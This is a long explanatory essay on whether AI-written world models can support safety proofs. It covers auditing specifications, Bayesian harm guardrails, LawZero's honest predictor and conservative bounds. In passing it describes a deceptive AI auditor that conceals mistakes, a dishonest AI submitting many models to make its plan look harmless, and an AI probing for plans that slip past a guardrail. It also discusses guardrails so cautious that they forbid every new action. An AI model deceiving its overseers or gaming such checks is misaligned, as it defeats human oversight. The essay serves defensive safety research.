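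Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, the programmers' accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without an explanation, and they felt more confident. This is a bad sign for world models that come with an AI's summary of their assumptions.

The experiment measured how well people read these assertions. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote them, but that doesn't change how well people read. An expert auditing a model of a power grid would know the subject better than the programmers did and spend longer than their two minutes or so per question. Still, a safety proof may need every entry to be right, and a reader with an even chance of spotting each of ten wrong entries would have about a one in a thousand chance of spotting them all.

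People can find problems in AI-written specifications by reading them. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants assessed specifications that an AI wrote from food-safety regulations, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible issues. It is harder to find out how many issues they missed.

### Entries that aren't there

A reader who checks every line of a model can still miss an omission, because nothing on the page points to it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required that every item in the result come from both lists and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to include all the shared items, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it.

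*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured this weakness in AI reviewers. The researchers took 240 lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and made two versions of each, one with two wrong answers added and one with two right answers removed. They then asked language models to repair the lists. The models caught between 71% and 86% of the wrong answers. The two smaller models restored 10% and 15% of the missing right answers. The largest restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported answers to each list that had nothing wrong with it.

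These were old, fairly weak models, and current ones would probably do better, but the explanation should still apply to any reviewer, including a person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) argues that a reviewer can only ask about candidates it can name. To confirm that a list of hazards is complete, the reviewer has to produce the complete list.

Adding experts helps if they think of different things, but people with the same training often take the same things for granted. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal into Lean. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and specialists would presumably have filled them in without noticing. A verifier doesn't fill in missing assumptions, and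 an assumption everyone takes for granted about a power grid might be false.

### AI auditors

AI found those seven gaps in the papers. The researchers had translated the theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes. The models also found errors in 11 of the 50 translations that human reviewers had passed. Nobody has found another error since the researchers published the collection.

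Earlier AI auditors did less well. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, an AI reviewed its own work several times without catching three false statements. It kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger changes to the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples. A more structured AI audit in *Fyan* (2026) caught about 83% of mismatched statements. The ones it missed are dangerous because later proofs build on them and nobody checks them again.

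These auditors all had a text to compare the formal version with, but no such text exists for a power grid. The manuals describe how the equipment should work, and they may be wrong too.

When an AI auditor finds a mistake, people don't need to trust it, because it can give them a specific case that anyone can check, such as two short lists for which the assertion rejects the right answer. But when it reports that it found no mistakes, they have to trust it, and a deceptive auditor could have left out an important one.

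Some checks reduce how much people have to take on trust. If one line of a tank model required the gain to be at most 2 and another required it to be at least 3, no tank could fit the model, so a verifier could prove any controller safe. *Fyan* found a Lean theorem with this kind of flaw. A reader could easily miss the contradiction if the two lines were hundreds of lines apart, but a program can search for one course of events that the model allows and warn people if there is none.

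Proofs that come too easily are another warning sign. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how an AI solved one of Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version was weaker than the one Erdős meant. Nobody had noticed the difference until the AI found a trivial proof. Auditors could look for such proofs on purpose, for example by asking the verifier to approve a controller that never turns the cooler on. If the verifier approves it, the model has left out the heat.

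*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of open problems in Lean, combines many of these methods. Experts must review every contribution, AI systems compare it with its source and try to prove it, and more than a third of the collection's statements exist to test or support its definitions. By October 2026 it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't have the intended meaning, or about one correction for every seven statements. This happened in a field where the readers are experts and nothing has to be measured.

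Asking people about specific cases seems to work much better than asking them to approve a formula. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which has an AI write several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different answers, and asks the user which answers are right. In a 2024 study by Fakhoury and colleagues, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. An AI could ask a factory engineer a similar question: "It's 38 degrees outside, the tank is at 44 and the cooler is off. Could it reach 48 at the next step?" An engineer who had read `g ≤ 2` without objecting might well notice the problem when asked this. But the tool would ask only if at least one candidate model included the effect of hot weather.

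### Whether the proof describes this machine

Even if the model is good, a regulator or customer still has to know that the proof applies to the machine in front of them. The proof is about a machine described in a file, and Dickson asks how anyone can know that the two are the same. The real machine's circuits might differ from the design, or somebody might have installed a back door. The user of an online chatbot can't even look at the machine.

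Ammann's reply is to tie the proof to the machine with cryptography. One established method, called remote attestation, works roughly like this:

1. The proof identifies the approved software by its hash.
2. When the machine starts, a security chip computes the hash of the software it is loading.
3. The regulator sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and the hash with a secret key that never leaves it.
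4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the proof.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The method works at a distance, so it also partly answers Dickson's point about chatbots. But the regulator has to trust the company that made the chip and put the key in it, and has to know that nobody has tampered with the chip since. Ammann therefore also relies on tamper-proof hardware and mentions flexHEG, a proposed kind of security hardware for AI chips. A related approach is tamper-evident hardware, which shows whether somebody has opened it and may erase its key if they do. The programme's 2026 thesis still counts all this as an open challenge and says existing methods need further work.

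Companies may also want to keep their designs secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could convince a regulator that its controller meets the specification without revealing the controller. But the regulator's experts would still need to read the world model's assumptions, because nobody can judge whether a hidden model fits reality.

Cryptography also can't verify the physical condition of the tank. A valid signature doesn't show that the cooler removes 3 degrees, that the insulation is dry or that the thermometer is still in the liquid. Somebody has to measure these things on site, and again as the equipment ages. A seal shows that nobody has opened a chip since it left the factory, but not that the factory built it to the design. To check that, inspectors would have to watch the manufacturing or take some of the chips apart.

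Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive, continuous inspection, and warns that giving inspectors so much access creates security risks. Such inspection seems necessary for pumps, sensors and anything else that wears out or that people can easily reach. A sealed chip should need much less inspection once it has left the factory.

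## Does using many models instead of one solve the problem?

An engineer who can't tell which of several world models is right could keep them all. The factory tank's log, for example, was consistent with three models: one in which the limit on heat gain is constant, one in which hot weather raises it, and one in which old insulation raises it. The engineer can then ask what the controller would do in each.

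Bayesian updating is the standard way to decide how seriously to take each model. Every model starts with a prior, which is its probability before the data arrive. The posterior is its probability afterwards, and it follows from the rule

posterior ∝ prior × probability the model gave to the data,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The posteriors are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the gain exceeds 2 degrees on 1% of steps in one model and on 10% in another, and the engineers initially consider the models equally likely. The gain then stays at or below 2 degrees for 20 steps. The probability of this is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, under the first model and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, under the second. The posterior probability of the first model is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12), or about 87%.

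Data change the odds between two models only if the models assigned the data different probabilities. The hot-weather model and the model with a constant limit make identical predictions for cool days, so even a million cool days wouldn't change their odds. Updating keeps the hot-weather model among the candidates but doesn't remove the underdetermination.

### Averaging the models or acting on the most worrying one

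Suppose an AI proposes an action, and three models disagree about how likely it is to cause harm.

| Model | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to the average prediction, 0.0117, or about 1.2%. A more cautious engineer might use the worst prediction among models with a posterior above 5%, which is 2%, or the worst prediction from any model, which is 90%. If the factory accepts risks of up to 1.5%, the action is allowed under the average but blocked under both cautious rules.

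If the posteriors are right, the average is the right figure, and about 12 in 1,000 decisions like this one would end in harm. But three-quarters of the average comes from model C, so it depends heavily on C's posterior, which is small and hard to get right. If that posterior were 5% instead of 1%, with the difference taken from A's, the average would be nearly 5%.

Suppose the true model is a fourth one, D, that nobody thought of, and it gives a 50% chance of harm. The average is then too low by a factor of about 43, and the 2% figure by a factor of 25. The 90% figure is high enough, but only by luck, since C has nothing to do with D. The three posteriors still add up to 1, so the table doesn't show that a model is missing.

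### What Bengio and colleagues proved

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines when a cautious rule gives a guarantee. It uses the example of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. The theorems extend this to members who aren't equally credible.

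The simpler theorem is for independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from a distribution that never changes. It assumes that the models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that no two of them give the observations the same probabilities, and that the true model is on the list with a prior above zero. The rule is to find the model with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, and to use that model's chance of harm. After enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true risk. The argument has three steps:

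1. The true model produced the data, so on average each observation favours it over any rival. Its posterior approaches 1, and from some point on it is the most probable model.
2. Suppose that after this point a different model has the largest product.
3. That model has a lower posterior than the true one but at least as large a product, so its chance of harm must be higher.

For example, if the true model has a posterior of 0.6 and assigns harm a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.06. A rival model with a posterior of 0.2 reaches that product only if it assigns harm a probability of at least 0.3.

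In the table above, this rule picks model C, which gives a risk of 90%, so it would block an action whose average risk is 1.2%. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough, so nobody using it could tell whether they had enough.

Independence is unrealistic for an AI that acts, because what it observes depends on what it did earlier. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and let several models make the same predictions. The true model must still be on the list with a prior above zero. The rule now uses a plausible set. A model belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every more probable model. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

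true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm in the plausible set,

and this holds at every moment from the first observation onwards.

The proof depends on how far the true model's posterior can fall. Unlucky data can make the true model look improbable for a while, but if the data come from that model, 1 divided by its posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, people could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price. In the same way, the true model's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. If its prior was 0.1, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.005, in which case any α below 0.005 will keep the true model in the plausible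 set.

How cautious this is depends on α. With α at 0.05, the plausible set in the table contains only A and B, and the bound is 2%. But if the three models started with equal priors, that α supports a guarantee of less than 85%, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.017. At 0.01 or less, the set also includes C and the bound rises to 90%.

The theorem also applies to a problem with measuring harm. Suppose one model predicts when the tank overheats and another predicts when the thermometer records overheating. As long as the thermometer works, no data can distinguish the two models. If it fails, the thermometer model will fit the data better, but it is the wrong model for safety. A small enough α very probably keeps both models in the set until the first failure, so an AI could avoid actions that might tamper with the thermometer, provided the model of real overheating counts tampering as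 harm.

### A simulation with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden subset of the features determines its average payout. The player knows each machine's features but not which ones count, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate models. The player wants large payouts, but a payout above a fixed limit blows up the machine and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. A guardrail forbids any machine whose estimated chance of exploding is too high.

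The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. Averaging over the models prevented every explosion when the permitted risk was low enough, but allowed frequent explosions when it was higher. The plausible-set rule's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every machine, so the player was safe but earned very little. With α near 1, it rejected few machines, and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, though at some settings it led to more explosions and smaller winnings.

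Even a guardrail that used the true model allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per turn. A player who takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has only a 7% chance of surviving them all.

These results give little reason to prefer the cautious rule at usable settings. For a 95% guarantee in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000, and at values that low the guardrail rejects almost everything. The game was also easier for all the methods because the computer drew the hidden subset from the same 1,024 possibilities that the player considered, with the same probabilities. The true model was therefore always on the list, and the results don't show what happens when it is missing.

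### When the true model is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of these theorems, argues that this assumption restates the original problem. To know that the list contains a correct model of the world, someone has to check the models against the world, which is the adequacy check the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

This is mostly right, but a list of models is easier to get right than a single model, because only one model on the list has to be adequate and the engineers don't need to know which. If they can't agree whether hot weather matters, they can include a model in which it does. The list still fails if there is a hazard nobody thinks of.

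Even when the true model is missing, there is an approximately correct fallback for prediction, contrary to another claim in the critique. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the models nearest to the truth, meaning those with the smallest relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average, over real observations, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. But the nearest model in this sense can be badly wrong about harm.

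Suppose the tank's temperature really rises on half of all steps, and independently of this, the cooler fails on one step in 1,000. The engineers have two models:

- The everyday model has the temperature rising on 50% of steps, which is exactly right, but has the cooler failing on one step in 100,000.
- The failure model has the right failure rate, but has the temperature rising on 60% of steps.

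The everyday model's relative entropy is about 0.004 and the failure model's is about 0.020, so the everyday model is nearer the truth by this measure. It understates the failure rate a hundredfold, but failures are rare, and the failure model's small errors about common events add up to more. After 10,000 steps, the odds in favour of the everyday model will almost certainly exceed a trillion to one. The failure model then drops out of any reasonable plausible set, so the cautious rule also uses the wrong failure rate.

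The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two models of it, biased by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 70% and the other 30%. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds favour the 70% model by about 4,800 to 1. Sooner or later there will have been ten more tails than heads, and the odds will favour the 30% model just as strongly. Someone relying on the posterior at either point would be nearly certain of a false model.

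One response is to make the list of models enormous. Bengio has taken this approach at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where he is co-president. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow any causal model that people could express in language, mathematics or computer code of any length. They assume that at least one of these models is correct, and argue that every known scientific model could be written in this way. This makes at least the existence of a correct model much more believable.

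But a list that long has to give most of its models tiny priors. The prior intended in the 2026 paper falls exponentially with the length of the description. If it halves with each extra bit, a model that takes 1,000 bits to write, about as many as 125 characters of text, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹. For the plausible-set guarantee, α would have to be smaller still. Suppose a 100-bit clause is added to the true model, under which the next new kind of action is a disaster. The altered model is about 10³⁰ times less probable than the true one, but still far too probable to leave out. Past data can't count against it either, because the clause concerns only what nobody has tried, so the guardrail would have to forbid every new kind of action.

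Bengio and colleagues put this kind of overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions, which would give the AI evidence against some of the alarming models. That should help with actions the mentor can take, but less with the new plans people would want from a very capable AI.

### Why rare harms leave little data

Even if the true model is on the list, the data may take a long time to favour it. Suppose a grid has a one in 10,000 chance of a blackout each day. One model gives this rate and another gives one in a million, but they agree about everything else. There is a 37% chance of seeing no blackout in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, which would favour the false model by a factor of about 2.7. A single blackout would shift the odds towards the true model by a factor of 100, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from the event the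 guardrail is meant to prevent.

Engineers can do better by looking at causes. If a blackout happens only when three relays fail on the same day, and each relay fails on one day in 100, they can measure those failure rates within a few years. Multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout on any given day. But this assumes that the relays fail independently, and a heatwave might take out all three. Engineers would miss this if they measured only how often each relay fails, and not how often relays fail together.

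The theorem for independent data assumes that no two models give the observations the same probabilities, which excludes the hardest case. The constant-limit and hot-weather models of the tank give the same probabilities if the factory only collects data on cool days. The theorem for dependent data allows such pairs, and the cautious rule can keep both models in the plausible set. The best argument for the cautious rule over averaging is that it can protect against a danger that hasn't yet appeared in the data, if the list of models includes that danger with a reasonable prior.

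### Replacing the posterior with a neural network

Nobody can calculate a posterior over every possible program. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes training a neural network to estimate it. He points out that more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the true posterior without more data, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. This is useful, but the true posterior can still be wrong about the world. If the quiet years on the grid favoured the wrong model, a network that matched the posterior exactly would favour it too.

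The approximation also weakens the cautious rule, which works only if the search finds the model that predicts harm. If the system draws 100 models at random according to their posteriors, it has a 37% chance of never drawing model C, and then its highest estimate is 2% instead of 90%. Incomplete searches usually affect averages less, though this average would also be too low. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior. They also list as open problems how to work with partial models, since a full model of the world is too large to handle, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability.

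A network can be accurate on almost all questions and still be overconfident on a few. The 2026 paper acknowledges this and compares it to the way new experiments can overturn a well-established theory. These rare errors can do more damage when an AI is searching for a plan that passes the guardrail than when questions arrive at random. If the network wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, an AI that tries a few hundred different ones will probably get one through. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop the AI from learning to find such loopholes, and leave the question open.

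### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero's 2026 paper is mainly about a different danger, that the network estimating the probabilities might have its own goals. Such a network could get a harmful plan approved by reporting a low risk.

The proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish claims from facts. For example, a web page about a flat Earth enters the data as "this society claimed that the Earth is flat", and the Predictor must estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence events.

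The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the system estimates how likely releasing it is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If the risk is 30%, the system withholds the prediction. This guardrail uses the averaged probability, with a margin for error, rather than the probability from the most worrying plausible model.

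The main theorem in the paper by Bengio and colleagues is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm. These arguments are about a design, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

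If the theorem's assumptions hold, people would have good reason to trust the Predictor's honesty, which matters a great deal when an AI writes the models. But the theorem measures danger according to the posterior rather than the real world. Whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety case, along with deliberate misuse and larger agents built around the Predictor. An honest Predictor with data only from dry insulation could wrongly report that the tank was safe.

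### Do several AI-written models count as independent evidence?

In practice, a team would probably ask language models for a few dozen world models and compare them. If all the world models predict that a plan is safe, this should reassure the team only to the extent that the world models are unlikely to share the same mistakes.

Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of leaving out a certain hazard. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all five leave it out is one in 100,000. But suppose half of each model's 10% comes from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the instructions. Then the chance that all five leave it out is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher. Generating 50 models instead of five wouldn't bring the chance below 5%.

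Schwoebel and colleagues used agreement within an ensemble to check their AI-written programs. In their tests, this identified the faulty programs without mistakes, but they call it "a screen, not a proof" because programs written from the same ambiguous rule can share an error. Djaffal and colleagues found that, in their board games and other games with known rules, how well a world model matched the reference depended more on the game than on the language model that wrote it, which is a sign that errors have shared causes. Using language models from five companies therefore gives less variety than it might seem to.

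The nine programs that passed Aguilar Martín's tests with a rule missing are an even clearer case. If a team had used them as an ensemble, all nine would have made the same wrong prediction about the end of the game.

Counting models also isn't the same as calculating a posterior. If a language model writes 90 versions with a constant heat gain and ten in which hot weather matters, the split shows what the language model tends to write, not that the constant gain is 90% probable. A dishonest AI could exploit this confusion by submitting hundreds of slightly different models in which its plan is harmless. These would lower a simple average of the predictions but not the worst prediction, as long as the team doesn't discard the worrying model for being outnumbered.

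Ensembles are more useful when their models disagree. If some models predict that the tank will overheat on hot days and others don't, the engineers know to measure the heat gain on a hot day. To get more disagreement, they could give different teams different sources, such as maintenance records, the physics of insulation and interviews with operators. This makes the models less likely to all leave out the same thing, though nobody can calculate by how much.

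### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, doubts that any such method can prove safety in an open world, where new kinds of things keep appearing. He argues that a controller can be cautious at the right times only if it has accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, and that a proof would need those estimates to be perfect. He considers this problem solved for ordinary chance variation in familiar conditions. Unfamiliar conditions are much harder, because the system has to detect that they are unfamiliar. A self-driving car might represent a new kind of electric scooter the same way as a bicycle, and then predict the scooter's speed wrongly but with high confidence. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that the car's internal representation will distinguish new things from known ones.

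*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treats safety in open worlds as a control problem, in which people keep detecting anomalies and near misses and never regard the design as finished.

Proponents of provable safety have accepted the general point but not all of its consequences. One who had argued for cars that provably don't cause accidents agreed that nobody can prove safety in an open world, but said this doesn't rule out narrower proofs. Removing every known technical flaw from software is worthwhile, even though an attacker could still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The two sides are fairly close on this, but still disagree about how much of the danger lies in the part that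 nobody can prove safe.

Dietterich's "perfect" is also a stricter standard than a safety bound needs. An upper bound can be much too high and still be valid. If the scooter's speed could be anything up to 50 kilometres an hour, the car can plan for the whole range without giving each speed a probability or identifying the kind of vehicle. But the bound must not be too low, either for the bicycles in the data or for a scooter nobody has encountered yet.

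## Can a deliberately pessimistic model be safe without being exact?

A conservative model allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. A car uses one when it plans for a scooter going at any speed up to 50 kilometres an hour. Such models are the proponents' main reply to the objection that no model matches reality. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction is accurate but not exact, because it is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. Ammann argues that a safety proof mainly needs accuracy.

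A model can also be very good without being conservative. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. According to Ammann, the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but it had no certified limit on how much the springs could differ from real rubber.

### What the model has to include

Write R for the set of all temperature histories that the factory's real tank could produce under a given controller, and M for the set that the model allows. The model is conservative if

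R ⊆ M,

which means that every history in R is also in M. This is the adequacy claim in symbols. M can contain any number of histories that never happen.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes this kind of inclusion as necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from a model to a system. If the model ruled out 51 degrees but the real tank could reach it, "the tank never reaches 51" would be true only in the model. A gap may still be harmless for a particular specification. For example, a heat gain above the model's limit matters little for this one if it happens only when the tank is at 20 degrees.

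How much the model has to include depends on the specification. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three versions of inclusion. The weakest requires only that each measurement lies within the model's range for that moment, which is enough to prove that a tank never passes 50. A stronger version requires that the model can reproduce the whole sequence of measurements. A specification such as "the temperature never rises three steps in a row" needs this, because separate ranges don't record which temperatures can follow which. The strongest version also covers the system's internal state. For a simulated drone, moving from the weakest version to the strongest made the ranges about 1.7 times as wide.

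Models usually also describe a system in less detail than it really has. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction to deal with this. Suppose the model records only whether the tank is "cool" (below 45), "warm" (45 to 50) or "hot" (above 50). There are two ways to get a description of the next step:

- Let the real tank take its step, then describe the result.
- Describe the tank as it is now, then let the model take its step.

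The model is a sound abstraction if the second route can produce every description that the first can. For example, if the real tank can go from 44 to 48, the model has to allow a step from "cool" to "warm". If this is true of every step from every state, it is true of histories of any length.

### Leaving things open

The simplest way to make a model conservative is to replace a number with an interval, such as a heat gain of 0 to 5 degrees per step. This is a form of nondeterminism, because the model assigns no probabilities to the values in the interval.

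An interval from 0 to 5 allows the gain to stay above 4 for ten steps in a row, which a heatwave could easily cause. A modeller who knows nothing else about the gain would be making a much stronger claim by treating every value in the interval as equally likely at each step, independently of the other steps. Under that assumption, such a run would happen about once in ten million tries.

The drawback is that the verifier has to cover every case. Even if the gain at each step can only be a whole number from 0 to 5, ten steps allow about 60 million possible sequences of gains. Verifiers rarely check them one at a time. A single inequality can cover them all. For example, if the tank is below 45 and gains at most 5, it ends below 50.

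Sometimes people know the range a probability falls in but not its exact value. Suppose the cooler's chance of failing to start is between one and three in 1,000, and the specification allows at most a 2.5% chance of any failure in ten starts. At a failure rate of two in 1,000, that chance is 2.0%, which would pass. But the verifier has to check every rate in the range, and at three in 1,000 the chance is 3.0%, so the design fails.

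Using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one is called imprecise probability. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed one version, infra-Bayesianism, which judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set and has rules for updating the set as data arrive. In its 2026 thesis, the British programme aims for a modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, the kind nobody can quantify.

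Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to model people, too. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. The world model could instead give a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against every behaviour in the class. This avoids having to predict what a person will do, but the class still has to include whatever the person actually does.

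### What a wider bound costs

The original proof for the tank allowed for a heat gain of at most 2 degrees a step. Suppose the engineers now allow for up to 5, to be cautious. The controller still runs the cooler whenever the tank is at 45 degrees or above.

The proof no longer works with the old cooler, which removes 3 degrees, because the model allows a gain of 5 at every step. The tank can go from 44 to 49, then to 51, 53 and upwards. The proof does work with a cooler that removes 6. A tank below 45 ends the step below 50, and a tank between 45 and 50 gains at most 5 and loses 6, so it gets cooler. The tank therefore stays below 50.

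| Largest heat gain allowed | Cooler that removes 3 | Cooler that removes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays below 47 | Stays below 47 |
| 3 | Stays below 48 | Stays below 48 |
| 5 | No limit | Stays below 50 |
| 6 | No limit | Stays below 51 |
| 7 | No limit | No limit |

The factory has had to buy a cooler twice as powerful, and its limit is now 50 instead of 47. To get back to 47, the controller would have to start cooling at 42. If the gain on an ordinary day is only 1 degree, the tank would drop from 42 to 37 each time the cooler ran, then climb back a degree at a time. A process that only works at 40 or above would be idle half the time to guard against heating that almost never happens. A cooler with adjustable power would waste less but cost more.

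Bounds also get looser when engineers combine them. Suppose two tanks share a steam pipe that can deliver a total of 5 degrees of heat per step. If separate teams model the tanks, each team has to allow for a gain of 5, so the combined model allows for 10, more than the pipe can deliver. The proof might then require twice as much cooling as the tanks could ever need.

### What supports the figure of 5

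If the true maximum gain is 7 degrees a step, even the proof with the larger cooler does not apply to the factory. A tank at 44 can reach 51 in one step, and if the gain stays at 7, it keeps climbing by a degree a step. How far the proof can be trusted therefore depends on where the figure of 5 came from.

The bound might come from a log. Suppose the factory records 999 runs and sets the bound at the largest gain it has seen. If the next run is like the others, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the next run has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the bound. But over the next 999 runs, the chance that at least one breaks it is one in two, because the largest gain of all 1,998 is as likely to come in the second half as in the first. Adding a margin helps, but the log doesn't show how much margin is enough.

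A calculation can give better support. If the only heat source is a steam pipe at a known temperature, an engineer can work out the gain for a tank with no insulation at all. If the answer is 5, it no longer matters whether the insulation is wet or has fallen off. The engineer still needs to know that there is no other heat source, but that is easier to check than the state of the insulation on every future day.

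Engineers can also make the bound true, for example by fitting a valve that can't let through more steam than the bound allows. A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says that engineers mostly "vastly overengineer" systems to dampen effects they have no good models of. The commenter offers this as an argument against deriving everything from physics, and it is a good one, but it also describes how engineers can get reliable bounds without an exact model.

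### Whether the starting conditions have to be complete

Dickson objects that a guarantee about the world would require "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data", and that nobody can collect such data for something like a human body. A Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that complete data would be critical for a deterministic model, in which each starting point leads to exactly one future, but not for a model that leaves quantities unspecified. The proof about the tank, for example, assumes that the tank starts below 45, but it holds whether the tank starts at 20 or 44.

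Proofs about much more complicated systems can work in the same way. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a theorem that, under ACAS X, the aircraft will never collide if they start anywhere within a certain region. The theorem relies on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts, but it doesn't require knowing the exact starting positions.

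Bounds need some data, though Ammann is right that they don't need complete data. If the thermometer can read a degree too low, the tank could be just under 46 degrees before the cooler starts, and the upper bound rises from 50 to 51. The error stays small because the tank doesn't magnify it. In a chaotic system, an error might double at every step, so 0.01 degrees would grow to about 10 degrees in ten steps. A bound wide enough to cover that would soon allow almost anything, so Dickson's objection still holds for such systems.

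### Whether useful bounds are feasible

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of the testing tool Hypothesis, objects more broadly, calling it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous bounds are feasible. A vacuous bound is too wide to prove anything. For example, "the heat gain is some number" is true, but it can't be used to prove any cooler safe. He asks for a demonstration project, and his claim can be tested against published cases from aviation and control engineering.

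The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X is probably the best example. Its advice comes from a table so large that checking it directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, instead prove that certain regions are safe, meaning that from anywhere in them the pilot has some manoeuvre that keeps the other aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The specification for ACAS X assumes that the pilot responds to a first instruction within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The pilot may also climb harder than instructed, so the proof covers infinitely many flight paths.

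Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues let it manoeuvre in any way, even one that makes a collision more likely, as long as its vertical acceleration stays below a limit, c. They need a limit because no proof is possible if the other aircraft can out-manoeuvre the pilot's own.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on c. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. Its pilot takes the full 5 seconds to respond and then does the minimum.

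| Upward acceleration of the other aircraft | Time until the climbing aircraft is 100 feet above it |
|---|---|
| None | About 10.5 seconds |
| 1 foot per second, each second | About 15 seconds |
| 2 feet per second, each second | Never |

Even the last of these accelerations is only about 6% of gravity. Any proof about aircraft that can accelerate more must assume that the pilot can climb harder or change direction.

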